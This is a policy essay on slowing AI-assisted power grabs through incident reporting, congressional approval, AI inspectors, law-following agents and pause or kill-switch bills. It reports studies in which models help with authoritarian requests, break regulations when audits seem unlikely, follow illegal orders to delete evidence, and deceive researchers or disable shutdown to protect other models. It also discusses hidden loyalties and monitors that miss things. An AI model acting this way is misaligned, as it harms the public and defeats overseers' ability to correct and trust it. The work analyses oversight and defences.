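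*Smoking Out the Alternatives to Dominant Executive Power*, a 2007 post on the law blog Opinio Juris, called courts the "least flexible, least adaptable institution" for responding to attacks and said they were designed to be slow. That may be true when the task is to prevent a terrorist attack, which depends on intelligence that judges do not have. Ruling on whether an order is lawful is closer to their normal work, and the French example suggests they can do it quickly. A judge with two days will still make more mistakes than one with six months, so a quick ruling should be temporary where possible.

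Congress can also speed up litigation by letting challenges to a law skip the trial courts. In April 2024 it passed a law that would ban TikTok from American app stores after 270 days unless the app's Chinese owner sold it, and that sent any challenges straight to a court of appeals. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law a week later, two days before the ban began. The courts had ruled in time, but on 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause several times, and the sale of the American business closed a year later.

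### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Most of the designs so far help only after someone has noticed the problem. Reporting deadlines are meant to speed up detection by requiring AI companies to tell officials what they know.

| Rules | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
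| New York, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm, such as to health or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The EU code covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires the companies that make these models to report serious incidents without undue delay whether or not they sign.

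All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't make it search harder for incidents. California's law would probably not have required Anthropic to report the false police tip even after finding it, because the law mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers.

The rules are even less suited to stopping a deliberate plan. A chief executive who had built a secret loyalty into military software would be the person responsible for reporting it. California's protection for employees who report serious dangers may be more useful in that case. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but Kornbluh puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion, so the fine alone would hardly deter a company that large.

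Reporting takes little effort, and a false alarm uses up only some staff time, although a flood of trivial reports could hide an important one. California also plans to designate independent organisations to verify AI risks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. They could find problems that a company had missed or chosen not to mention.

### Approving government AI before anyone uses it

A slow legislature is less of a problem if Congress has to approve an AI system before the government can use it, because the president has to wait. Cullen O'Keefe proposes this for the most dangerous uses in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), and suggests that these include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country. Government use of AI in these areas would be illegal by default, much as an existing law bars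 soldiers from policing Americans without specific permission.

To get an exception, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, who could use it and for what. Congress could demand changes, such as regular reports or an expiry date, and would then pass an ordinary law allowing that system and stating which later modifications were permitted. Congress would approve narrow AI tools, testing and development in advance. Officials who knowingly broke the rules and companies that knowingly helped them could face prosecution.

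O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate does not vote on every civil servant, because one bad employee can do only limited damage. But if a single AI system does most of a department's work, its design matters at least as much as who runs the department. He has also argued for law-following AI, but he thinks clever systems will find gaps in any set of rules. A hearing could consider how a particular system behaves in cases the rules don't cover.

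For example, O'Keefe imagines a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage and mortgage applications to find possible crimes. It might find thousands of real ones. A president could also use it to investigate political opponents while ignoring friends, and the opponents would find it very hard to prove in court that the government had singled them out.

This is probably the most useful of the designs against AI-assisted consolidation of power, because it applies before AI has replaced human officials. After that, an agency may have nobody left who would refuse an order. The president could veto the ban. If it became law anyway, officials could call a full deployment a test, or change an approved system without telling anyone. The Justice Department might decline to prosecute them, and the president could pardon them. A Congress controlled by a loyal party could also approve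 whatever the president asked for, as Hungary's parliament did for Orbán.

The drawback is that police and intelligence agencies might wait years for useful tools while Congress argued about other issues. O'Keefe accepts that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and proposes to exempt many agencies from the requirement. He also thinks members would need their own experts, since they could not safely rely on the executive to evaluate its own systems. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. O'Keefe wants a new research office with secure computers for testing AI systems, and with separate staff for each party so that members of both would trust its advice.

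## Could AI systems help institutions keep up?

AI could help courts and legislatures notice an abuse of power and stop it within days instead of months. Much of that speed would come from government AI agents that report on their own work and obey court orders automatically. But lawmakers would have to require these safeguards before a president wanted to avoid them, and developers cannot yet reliably show that an AI system will behave as they intended.

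### Giving Congress its own AI

*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), a short book on how to govern a society that relies on AI, argues that better laws will not be enough if the executive has much stronger AI than the people who oversee it. Its chapter *Rapid fire governance* proposes giving every member of Congress AI models as strong as the executive's best, and Congress as a whole as much computing power as the executive. Congress would also get automated inspectors, which both branches would vet for impartiality. The inspectors would monitor the executive's AI agents minute by minute, with access to all of the agents' instructions, reasoning and outputs.

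Live access to records would end the wait that slows inspectors general today. Congress could also add inspectors as fast as the executive added agents.

Congress may not need equal computing power to detect a large plan. If a plan involves 300 unlawful actions by AI agents and inspectors examine a random 1% of everything the agents do, they have a 95% chance of examining at least one of the 300 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If they recognise only a tenth of the unlawful actions they examine, the chance of catching the plan falls to 26%. So Fisher's demand for equally strong models seems more important than the demand for equal computing power. A random 1% check would miss a plan with only three unlawful actions about 97% of the time, so inspectors would have to examine every action of the most dangerous kinds, such as military orders.

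If the inspectors found a violation, Congress could suspend payments for the executive's AI computing. Fisher wants Congress to be able to do this quickly, because AI works so fast that a month's delay might allow years' worth of abuse. But under the 1983 Supreme Court ruling that weakened the War Powers Resolution, Congress would have to pass a law to suspend the payments, and the president could veto it. Congress could avoid the veto by funding the computing one month at a time, so that the money would stop if either house refused to renew it.

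Members of Congress might hesitate to let the money run out if the same computers handled pensions or air defence, so they would need to fund each agency's computing separately. A funding lapse would also work better against rented computers than government-owned ones, because a cloud company that stops getting paid has a reason to cut off service. A government data centre could keep running for as long as its staff and power supplier cooperated.

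Fisher expects that the executive will, by default, adopt AI before Congress and the courts, and therefore wants to equip those two branches first. O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons for the executive's advantage in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. The executive can act as a single body under the president, whereas members of Congress divide by party and seldom defend their institution together. The executive also has far more tasks to automate.

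The executive branch is already ahead of Congress in adopting AI. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Senate offices had chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools that senators were debating how to regulate. By then the Defense Department's GenAI.mil platform had been open for nine months. Some of Congress's interest in AI has little to do with oversight. *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Larreal, 2026) described Democrats who wanted their party to use more AI-made content in its messaging.

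Courts have reason to be careful with AI. In July 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that named people who were not parties to the case. The judge replaced the order and later told a senator that a law clerk had used an AI tool while drafting the original. Interim guidance for the federal courts, also from July 2025, cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI. Better tools could still help judges question the government's technical claims. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether courts should keep deferring to the executive's expertise if AI gives courts comparable expertise.

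Congress has a strong way to catch up because it funds the executive's AI. It could refuse to pay for any new model until its own inspectors had the same one. The president might veto that condition, and members of the president's party might not want to impose it. The condition would be easier to pass while neither party knew who would hold the presidency when the most capable AI agents became available.

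### Building checks into government agents

Inspectors would have less searching to do if government AI agents reported to Congress themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues propose researching whether developers could build agents that alert Congress to wrongdoing, send committees real-time updates, and automatically comply with subpoenas and court orders.

In the earlier example, an institution needs 75 days to respond, including 15 for the judges' decision. If automatic reports cut detection to one day and automatic compliance cut enforcement to one day, the response would take 17 days, even though the judges decided no faster.

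An agency's AI system might comply with court orders automatically. Suppose a judge orders an agency to stop cancelling grants, and the court sends the agency's AI system a digitally signed copy. The system would confirm the signature, identify the tasks the order covers, halt them and report back to the court, so officials would have no chance to delay or to read the order narrowly.

The designers would have to settle some legal questions in advance. In the March 2025 deportation case, government lawyers argued that a judge's spoken words were not an injunction. An automated system would need rules for spoken orders and for what to do during an appeal. A forged or mistaken order could halt a whole department.

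Automatic reports would also produce false alarms. If government agents took ten million actions a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, committees would receive 10,000 false reports daily. The committees would need their own AI to sort the reports, and they would also need a way to handle secret information. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that one AI system might audit another without revealing sensitive information. They also ask whether AI could give the remaining human staff an anonymous, untraceable way to report abuses.

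### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Law-following AI would act earlier still, by refusing to carry out unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the *Fordham Law Review*, argues for this approach and contrasts it with an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for the person it serves.

In one of their stories, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers might have refused the order, but the agents would refuse only if their developers had built them to.

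Older proposals of this kind had programmers translate a few laws into computer code. The article's proposal instead relies on language models' ability to read statutes and court decisions directly. That ability has improved quickly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that an OpenAI model earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and a later one earned several A+ grades in spring 2025.

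*Law-Following AI* proposes starting with AI agents used by government, because damages and prosecutions restrain officials less than they restrain companies. An agency would have to show that an agent follows the law before using it in a sensitive role. Congress could also declare void any official action by an agent that had not met this requirement. This would work well for a cancelled contract or a dismissal, since a court could treat the action as if it had never happened. It would not help people who had suffered harm that a court cannot undo. For such cases the article suggests technical barriers, such as chips that run only certified agents.

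The law is often unclear, and an AI agent would need some way to decide what the law requires. It could follow its own interpretation, but then it might act on a conclusion that almost no lawyer shares. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The agent would also have to disregard improper reasons for expecting to win, such as a judge who takes bribes or a president who will grant a pardon.

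The president's legal powers make this harder. Presidents, usually acting through the Justice Department, can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If agents had to accept those interpretations, a president could have a lawyer declare an illegal order legal, but if Congress let agents reject them, it might be intruding on the president's constitutional authority. The article leaves open whether agents should have to accept them.

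If courts settled every dispute, a single district judge might change the behaviour of every government agent in the country, so the article suggests randomly chosen panels of judges instead. Participants in the 2025 workshop asked whether an agent should follow a law's literal text or its purpose. Some also worried that rules police now enforce only occasionally would burden everyone if agents obeyed them perfectly.

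These doubts matter less for the worst orders. An order to kill a rival candidate is illegal on any serious reading of the law. If an order's legality is disputed, an agent could pause and consult a human lawyer. But people consolidating power often act where the law is disputed, or change the law first. Orbán's government rewrote Hungary's constitution by lawful votes, so law-following agents would have carried out most of its programme.

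Such agents could even strengthen a ruler who had already captured the legislature. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. An agent with that tendency would protect an autocrat's laws just as it would a democracy's.

### Do current models refuse?

Current models usually refuse an openly unlawful order, but many comply when the purpose is less obvious or their operator pushes them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of law-following AI, describes a test by Mavi and colleagues in which most models refused more than 90% of plainly unlawful military requests. The critique calls this ability fragile because someone misusing a model can disguise a request or spread it over several messages. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that real conflicts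 involve many ambiguous cases as well as clear violations.

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Hall measured how much disguising a request affects whether AI models comply. In March 2026, Hall gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, Hall asked directly for help, for example with using facial recognition to identify protest organisers. Claude and ChatGPT resisted all of these requests, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%.

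At the hardest level, Hall asked for a routine change to a computer program that plainly served an authoritarian purpose. All five models complied almost every time. ChatGPT, for example, fixed a bug in a database for scoring citizens' behaviour. AI agents in government would do a lot of routine work like this, and each might see only a small part of a larger plan.

The models Hall tested are no longer the newest. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, later reported that Anthropic had begun using the test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it. But training on a known test can improve the score more than the behaviour, so Hall wants to keep new scenarios secret.

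Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models in *PowerBench*. They sent 576 requests for help in shifting power to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The requests ranged from getting a promotion to gaining control over a society. None specified a method, so a model could not cite an illegal method as a reason to refuse. Another 192 requests would not have shifted anyone's power but touched on other things that models tend to refuse.

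| What the user wanted | Average share refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Something unrelated to power that models tend to refuse | 20.3% |

On average, the most compliant model refused about 1% of requests and the least compliant refused 35%. A president choosing among suppliers could therefore pick a model that hardly ever refuses. A low refusal rate is not always a fault, because some requests were to take a rival's job or market, which is usually legal. But on average, models helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society.

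The models refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, and the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests to take power. This might offer some protection in a government where agents pass orders to one another. But the experiment covered only single messages, and Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so refusal rates could differ in real use.

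Pressure from an employer can also make AI models less likely to obey the law. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models buy printer toner for an imaginary company. A regulation required the company to buy from a supplier with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions only stated the requirement, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time.

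Then the experimenters added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, while five models still complied every time. Across all the experiments, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Requests from managers to save money also led to many violations.

Some models thus weighed the drawbacks of breaking the law against the benefits, as an AI henchman would. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) also found that many models followed illegal instructions to protect a company's interests. However, Okamoto and colleagues found that the models they studied mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. An inspector with access to that reasoning could have found most of the violations quickly.

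A government has more influence over its AI agents than an ordinary user does, because it writes their standing instructions. *AuAu* (2026) found that a simple authoritarian instruction from an operator greatly increased authoritarian behaviour, and only two of 17 models proved robust. Hall concedes that a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get round a model's own safeguards, and argues for limits outside the model. Such tests are therefore most useful when someone other than the president decides which models the government may use and who can change them.

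### Rival models as auditors

Whoever makes that decision has to know whether a model contains a secret loyalty to a company or an official. Fisher proposes that AI systems from several independent developers audit one another. The auditors would examine the training data and methods as well as the finished model. To protect trade secrets, an auditing system would keep no memory of what it had seen unless it found a violation.

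Several AI auditors are much better than one if their mistakes are independent. If each has a 20% chance of missing a secret loyalty, three would all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if 10% of secret loyalties are hidden in ways that no available model can detect, adding auditors can't reduce the chance of missing one below 10%. Models trained on much of the same data may well share such weaknesses.

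The auditors may also be weaker than the system they examine, especially if a company keeps its best model to itself. To compensate, they could run the same test thousands of times and study the training data, which the system cannot change afterwards. Rival companies also have a commercial reason to find faults in each other's products, though this could lead them to exaggerate.

Hidden loyalties could spread if AI systems build their successors, because a disloyal system might pass on its loyalty or approve a disloyal successor. Fisher proposes a "trust relay", in which people would first audit human-built AI systems using ordinary safeguards such as whistleblowers, and those systems would then audit the next generation. The relay has to begin before AI takes over the work of building AI, which may happen soon, since AI agents already do much of the coding at the leading companies. Fisher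 also proposes running several relays in parallel, so that one failure would not corrupt them all.

Even separately built models might not stay independent of each other. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment in which AI models given a simple task deceived researchers and disabled shutdown to protect other AI models. An AI auditor that behaved this way might hide a fault in the system it was meant to check. People would therefore need to test the auditors too, for example by planting faults to see whether the auditors reported them.

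Examining a model's internal activity could reveal things that its answers do not show. Anthropic's interpretability team has built tools that translate this activity into text, and the company already bases some of its monitors on them. But Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026 that the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Outside testers have also found gaps in the system one developer used to monitor its own agents. For now, an audit could support a decision to trust a government AI system, but it should not be the only basis for it.

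In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar raised a different objection, that audits meant to stop a company's coup could make a president's coup easier. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to disable its models if a government used them to seize power, and a good audit would get that mechanism removed. Law-following AI offers a partial answer, because a company could openly build models that refuse illegal orders, and auditors could confirm that the models refused everyone's illegal orders, including the company's. But a government that wanted obedient models would then know which suppliers to avoid, so the law would have to require all suppliers to build in the refusal.

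### Faster agreement and a better-informed public

AI could also help people reach decisions faster. Davidson told Gultasli that he preferred building AI into democratic institutions to giving one leader more authority. He imagined Britain and Germany negotiating an arms agreement. Each government would explain its political, military and economic limits to an AI system, and the two systems would explore thousands of possible deals. Within a day they might produce a proposal that suited both sides better than one reached through months of diplomacy. Human leaders would still decide whether to accept it.

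Members of Congress could negotiate a law in a similar way, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could help them quickly draft one that both parties would support. This would work best where the parties want a deal but struggle to find one. If one party benefits from having no law, faster negotiation would only reveal the deadlock sooner. Whoever controlled the systems could also learn the most each side would concede, or favour one side, so each would need a system it trusted.

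AI may be more useful for checking legislation quickly than for drafting it quickly. In September 2001, negotiators had two days to find and remove a dangerous phrase from the resolution authorising military force. An AI system could compare each new draft with existing law in minutes and list every power the draft would add. Citizens with the same tool could follow rapid changes in the law, which would weaken Madison's objection that such changes favour a shrewd and wealthy few.

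Hadshar is enthusiastic about AI tools that help people, particularly journalists and courts, make sense of events. She expects journalists and courts to get more and more of their information through AI. Fisher imagines a personal AI system that reads speeches, court rulings and presidential orders directly and looks for contradictions. To let people verify it, developers would publish the model's training data and methods, and every citizen would receive a guaranteed amount of computing power.

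Today's chatbots might give people less help in criticising a government as it becomes more repressive. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about online content, asked ten commercial models to write material criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34% of those about countries with restrictive rules. The tests ran from Australia, mostly on computers in the United States, so the models were refusing even where the criticism was legal.

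Tools that help people organise would also help plotters, as Hadshar acknowledged. But she thought such tools might make the majority more powerful than it has been, because large numbers of people could coordinate quickly in their own interest. A small group of plotters can already meet in a room, so easier coordination probably helps a scattered public more. It would help the public much less if the plotters already commanded an army of obedient machines, because they would no longer need the public's cooperation.

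## Would slowing AI development give institutions enough time?

Governments could slow AI development instead of speeding up courts and legislatures. This would give institutions more time before a consolidation of power became irreversible, but it would not make them respond faster. In late 2026, American politicians and officials proposed a ban on AI that improves AI, a compulsory off switch for the largest models, and a state power to shut down dangerous ones. None of these proposals had become law by 5 December.

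Half of US adults want a pause in AI development, according to a poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026). Support crosses party lines. In September, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, joined Senator Bernie Sanders in urging the government to slow down, according to *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (Oliphant, 2026).

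### What the proposals would do

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest bill in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban such systems permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

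The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders would also stop work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill would restrict AI self-improvement by banning anyone from developing, possessing, funding or using a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even inside a company. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI building better AI, only once and does not define it. Its sponsors say today's models can already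 automate research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems that companies now use. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" limited to self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is much narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users. They would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers a model only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before.

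Those conditions leave out any model that a company keeps for its own research, the kind a software feedback loop would use. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it might therefore not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but their draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

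California's plan comes from a report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned and released on 18 November. It recommends that the state set safety standards for AI companies, require independent tests from training onwards, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to prove that their shutdown mechanisms work, according to Kornbluh.

The state could also cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes this as a model designing its own successor "without human input". That definition is much narrower than the trait in the Sanders and Casar bill. METR found in October that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of training, so a cap using this definition would probably not restrict anyone yet. A company might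 also avoid the cap by having an engineer approve each step.

| Proposal | Covers unreleased models? | Who decides | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Yes | A new federal department | Introduced in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| California report | Yes | The state | Recommendations only |

Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Sanders's proposed ban was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over the House in January, but Trump could veto anything they pass. Lieu wants Congress to pass his own bill before January, because bills that haven't passed expire when the session ends.

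California may act sooner. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Congress could limit what the state can require. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would stop states from adding new rules on AI audits and incident reports, though one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

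### Deciding which models to slow

A regulator has to know which models to stop. Several laws identify models by training compute, the number of operations used to train them, because a company can estimate it in advance. California's existing safety law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But by the figures in Kaplan's December paper on pacing the frontier, a pause with the same threshold could have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

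A lower threshold would help for a while. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of California's. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company can match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, and it would cover more and more small developers.

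The $100 million test in the AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, not far below California's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the threshold measured in operations rises while better algorithms reduce the number a powerful model needs. The bill directs the Homeland Security secretary to update its definitions every year and to consider what models can do, so a willing secretary could correct the problem.

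Counting computing operations is also a poor way to track research inside a company, where better algorithms can bring rapid progress without a new data centre that outsiders would notice. A pause could instead limit the computing power that companies use for experiments.

Cotra's simple model gives a rough idea of how strict a limit on computing power for experiments would have to be. If labour and computing power matter equally, cutting computing power to a quarter halves the pace of discovery, but the pace returns to its original level if better AI agents then do four times as much work. Inspectors would also need access to company records, because a chip running an experiment looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

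Construction is easier to monitor. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres to "buy time" for federal rules, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The moratorium would slow growth in computing power, but companies could keep improving their software on the chips they already had.

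### Slowing down by agreement or by lawsuit

Some AI companies might slow down voluntarily if their competitors did too. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

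Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about such a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust*.

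Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, so the subscribers may well lose. But their lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even useful talks. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to agree with each other.

On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

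A judge would have to interpret a consumer protection law very broadly to stop a whole field of research. Unless the court issued a temporary order, the companies being sued could release several generations of models before a final judgment. An injunction would also bind only those companies, so their competitors could continue.

### If rivals keep going

Trump calls AI development a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it, Roll Call reported. If the United States alone paused for six months, a Chinese company that was six months behind and kept working at the same pace would erase the American lead. Davidson thinks it would be very dangerous for China to develop superintelligence first.

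Casar replied to this objection that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it does not address foreign competitors. The bill's provisions are a better answer, since they would make export controls and international agreements part of US policy. Chinese labs may also depend on American ones. Kornbluh writes that they have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. If copying accounts for much of their progress, an American pause would slow them too, though probably by less.

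Davidson proposes preparing an international agreement now and using it later. He told Gultasli that he did not think the moment had come to pause AI altogether, but that a coordinated pause might soon become "absolutely necessary". Governments that waited for a crisis before negotiating would lose valuable time. He thought China might accept a deal because it is not in the strongest position in the race and could gain a larger role in governing AI.

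Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told members of Canada's parliament that governments should build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development before they have the political will to use them, according to openparliament.ca.

An agreement prepared in advance could name the inspectors, list the data centres they may enter and set the consequences for cheating. Inspectors would have to detect cheating quickly, because in the faster runs of Davidson's model a country that secretly broke the agreement could be far ahead before the next annual inspection. Other governments would also need time to respond, so inspectors would probably have to be on site permanently.

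### Who holds the switch

The ability to stop AI companies could itself help someone consolidate power, and the US government already has it. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar only foreign nationals from its two newest models. But Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Rozenshtein argued that no coherent legal framework governs when the government may do this, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

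A statute could restrain the executive as well as strengthen it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary could issue an order only after determining that a qualifying incident had occurred, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally killing at least ten people. The order would have to be proportionate, and Congress would get a report.

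These limits are weak. The secretary would have to consult two other officials, but both also serve the president. The report to Congress has no deadline. Another qualifying incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines broadly enough to include a model pursuing almost any goal its developer did not intend. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the order would stay in force during reconsideration, and the bill provides no automatic stay during the court case. That court took more than five months to rule on Anthropic's challenge to the Defense Department after refusing interim relief.

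A president who wanted obedient models could use shutdown orders only against suppliers whose models refused instructions. In the dispute over the Defense Department's ban, Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Congress could reduce the risk of this abuse by making every shutdown order expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. If the model really was dangerous, the government should be able to persuade a judge in that time.

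The bill would also do little to stop a person from using AI to seize power. It mainly covers models that act against their developers' or operators' wishes, and in an AI-enabled coup the models would be following someone's instructions. A secret loyalty might count as an intention hidden from monitors, but someone would have to discover it first. The bill covers government AI agents only if a company that meets its revenue test operates them.

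TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* points out that government orders cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Even a well-designed shutdown switch has this limit, which matters most for open-weight models because their developers let anyone run a copy.

### How much time would a delay buy?

Limiting the speed of AI development would give institutions more time to respond to changes as they happen, which a pause would not. Suppose an intelligence explosion would produce ten years of AI progress in one. A one-year pause beforehand would give lawmakers an extra year to prepare, but the ten years of progress would still arrive within a year once the pause ended, and might arrive even faster if companies had used the pause to buy more chips. A limit of twice the usual pace would spread the same progress over five years. Lawmakers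 who needed two years to respond to a new danger would then face four years of progress in the meantime, instead of all ten.

In 2023 more than a thousand researchers and business leaders called for a pause of at least six months. California took longer than six months, though less than nine, to pass its AI safety law, and the EU needed three years for the AI Act. But Senator Kelly's plan would give experts six months to write safety standards, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 90 days for its first rules. A short pause could therefore be long enough if Congress had already passed the law and agencies only had to fill in the details.

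Institutions may not use the time well. The companies did not pause in 2023, and Congress has not since passed a law on the most powerful models. The federal centre that tests AI has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs, according to Kornbluh. A pause would not by itself give the centre more staff.

Sanders and Casar try to solve this by continuing the pause until the new department has set its rules. This would work like an automatic rule, since companies that wanted to resume work would press the government to finish the rules. But the president would choose the department's head, and could prolong the pause by leaving the post empty or end it early with weak rules.

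A pause on new models also would not stop anyone from using existing ones. In the earlier example, a consolidation of power took 93 days because installing obedient AI systems across the government took 90 of them. If the systems already available are good enough for that work, pausing development of better ones would not lengthen the 93 days. A president could use the pause to install existing systems while Congress argued about the next generation. Requiring Congress to approve each sensitive government system, as O'Keefe proposes, would delay that installation while letting AI companies continue their research.
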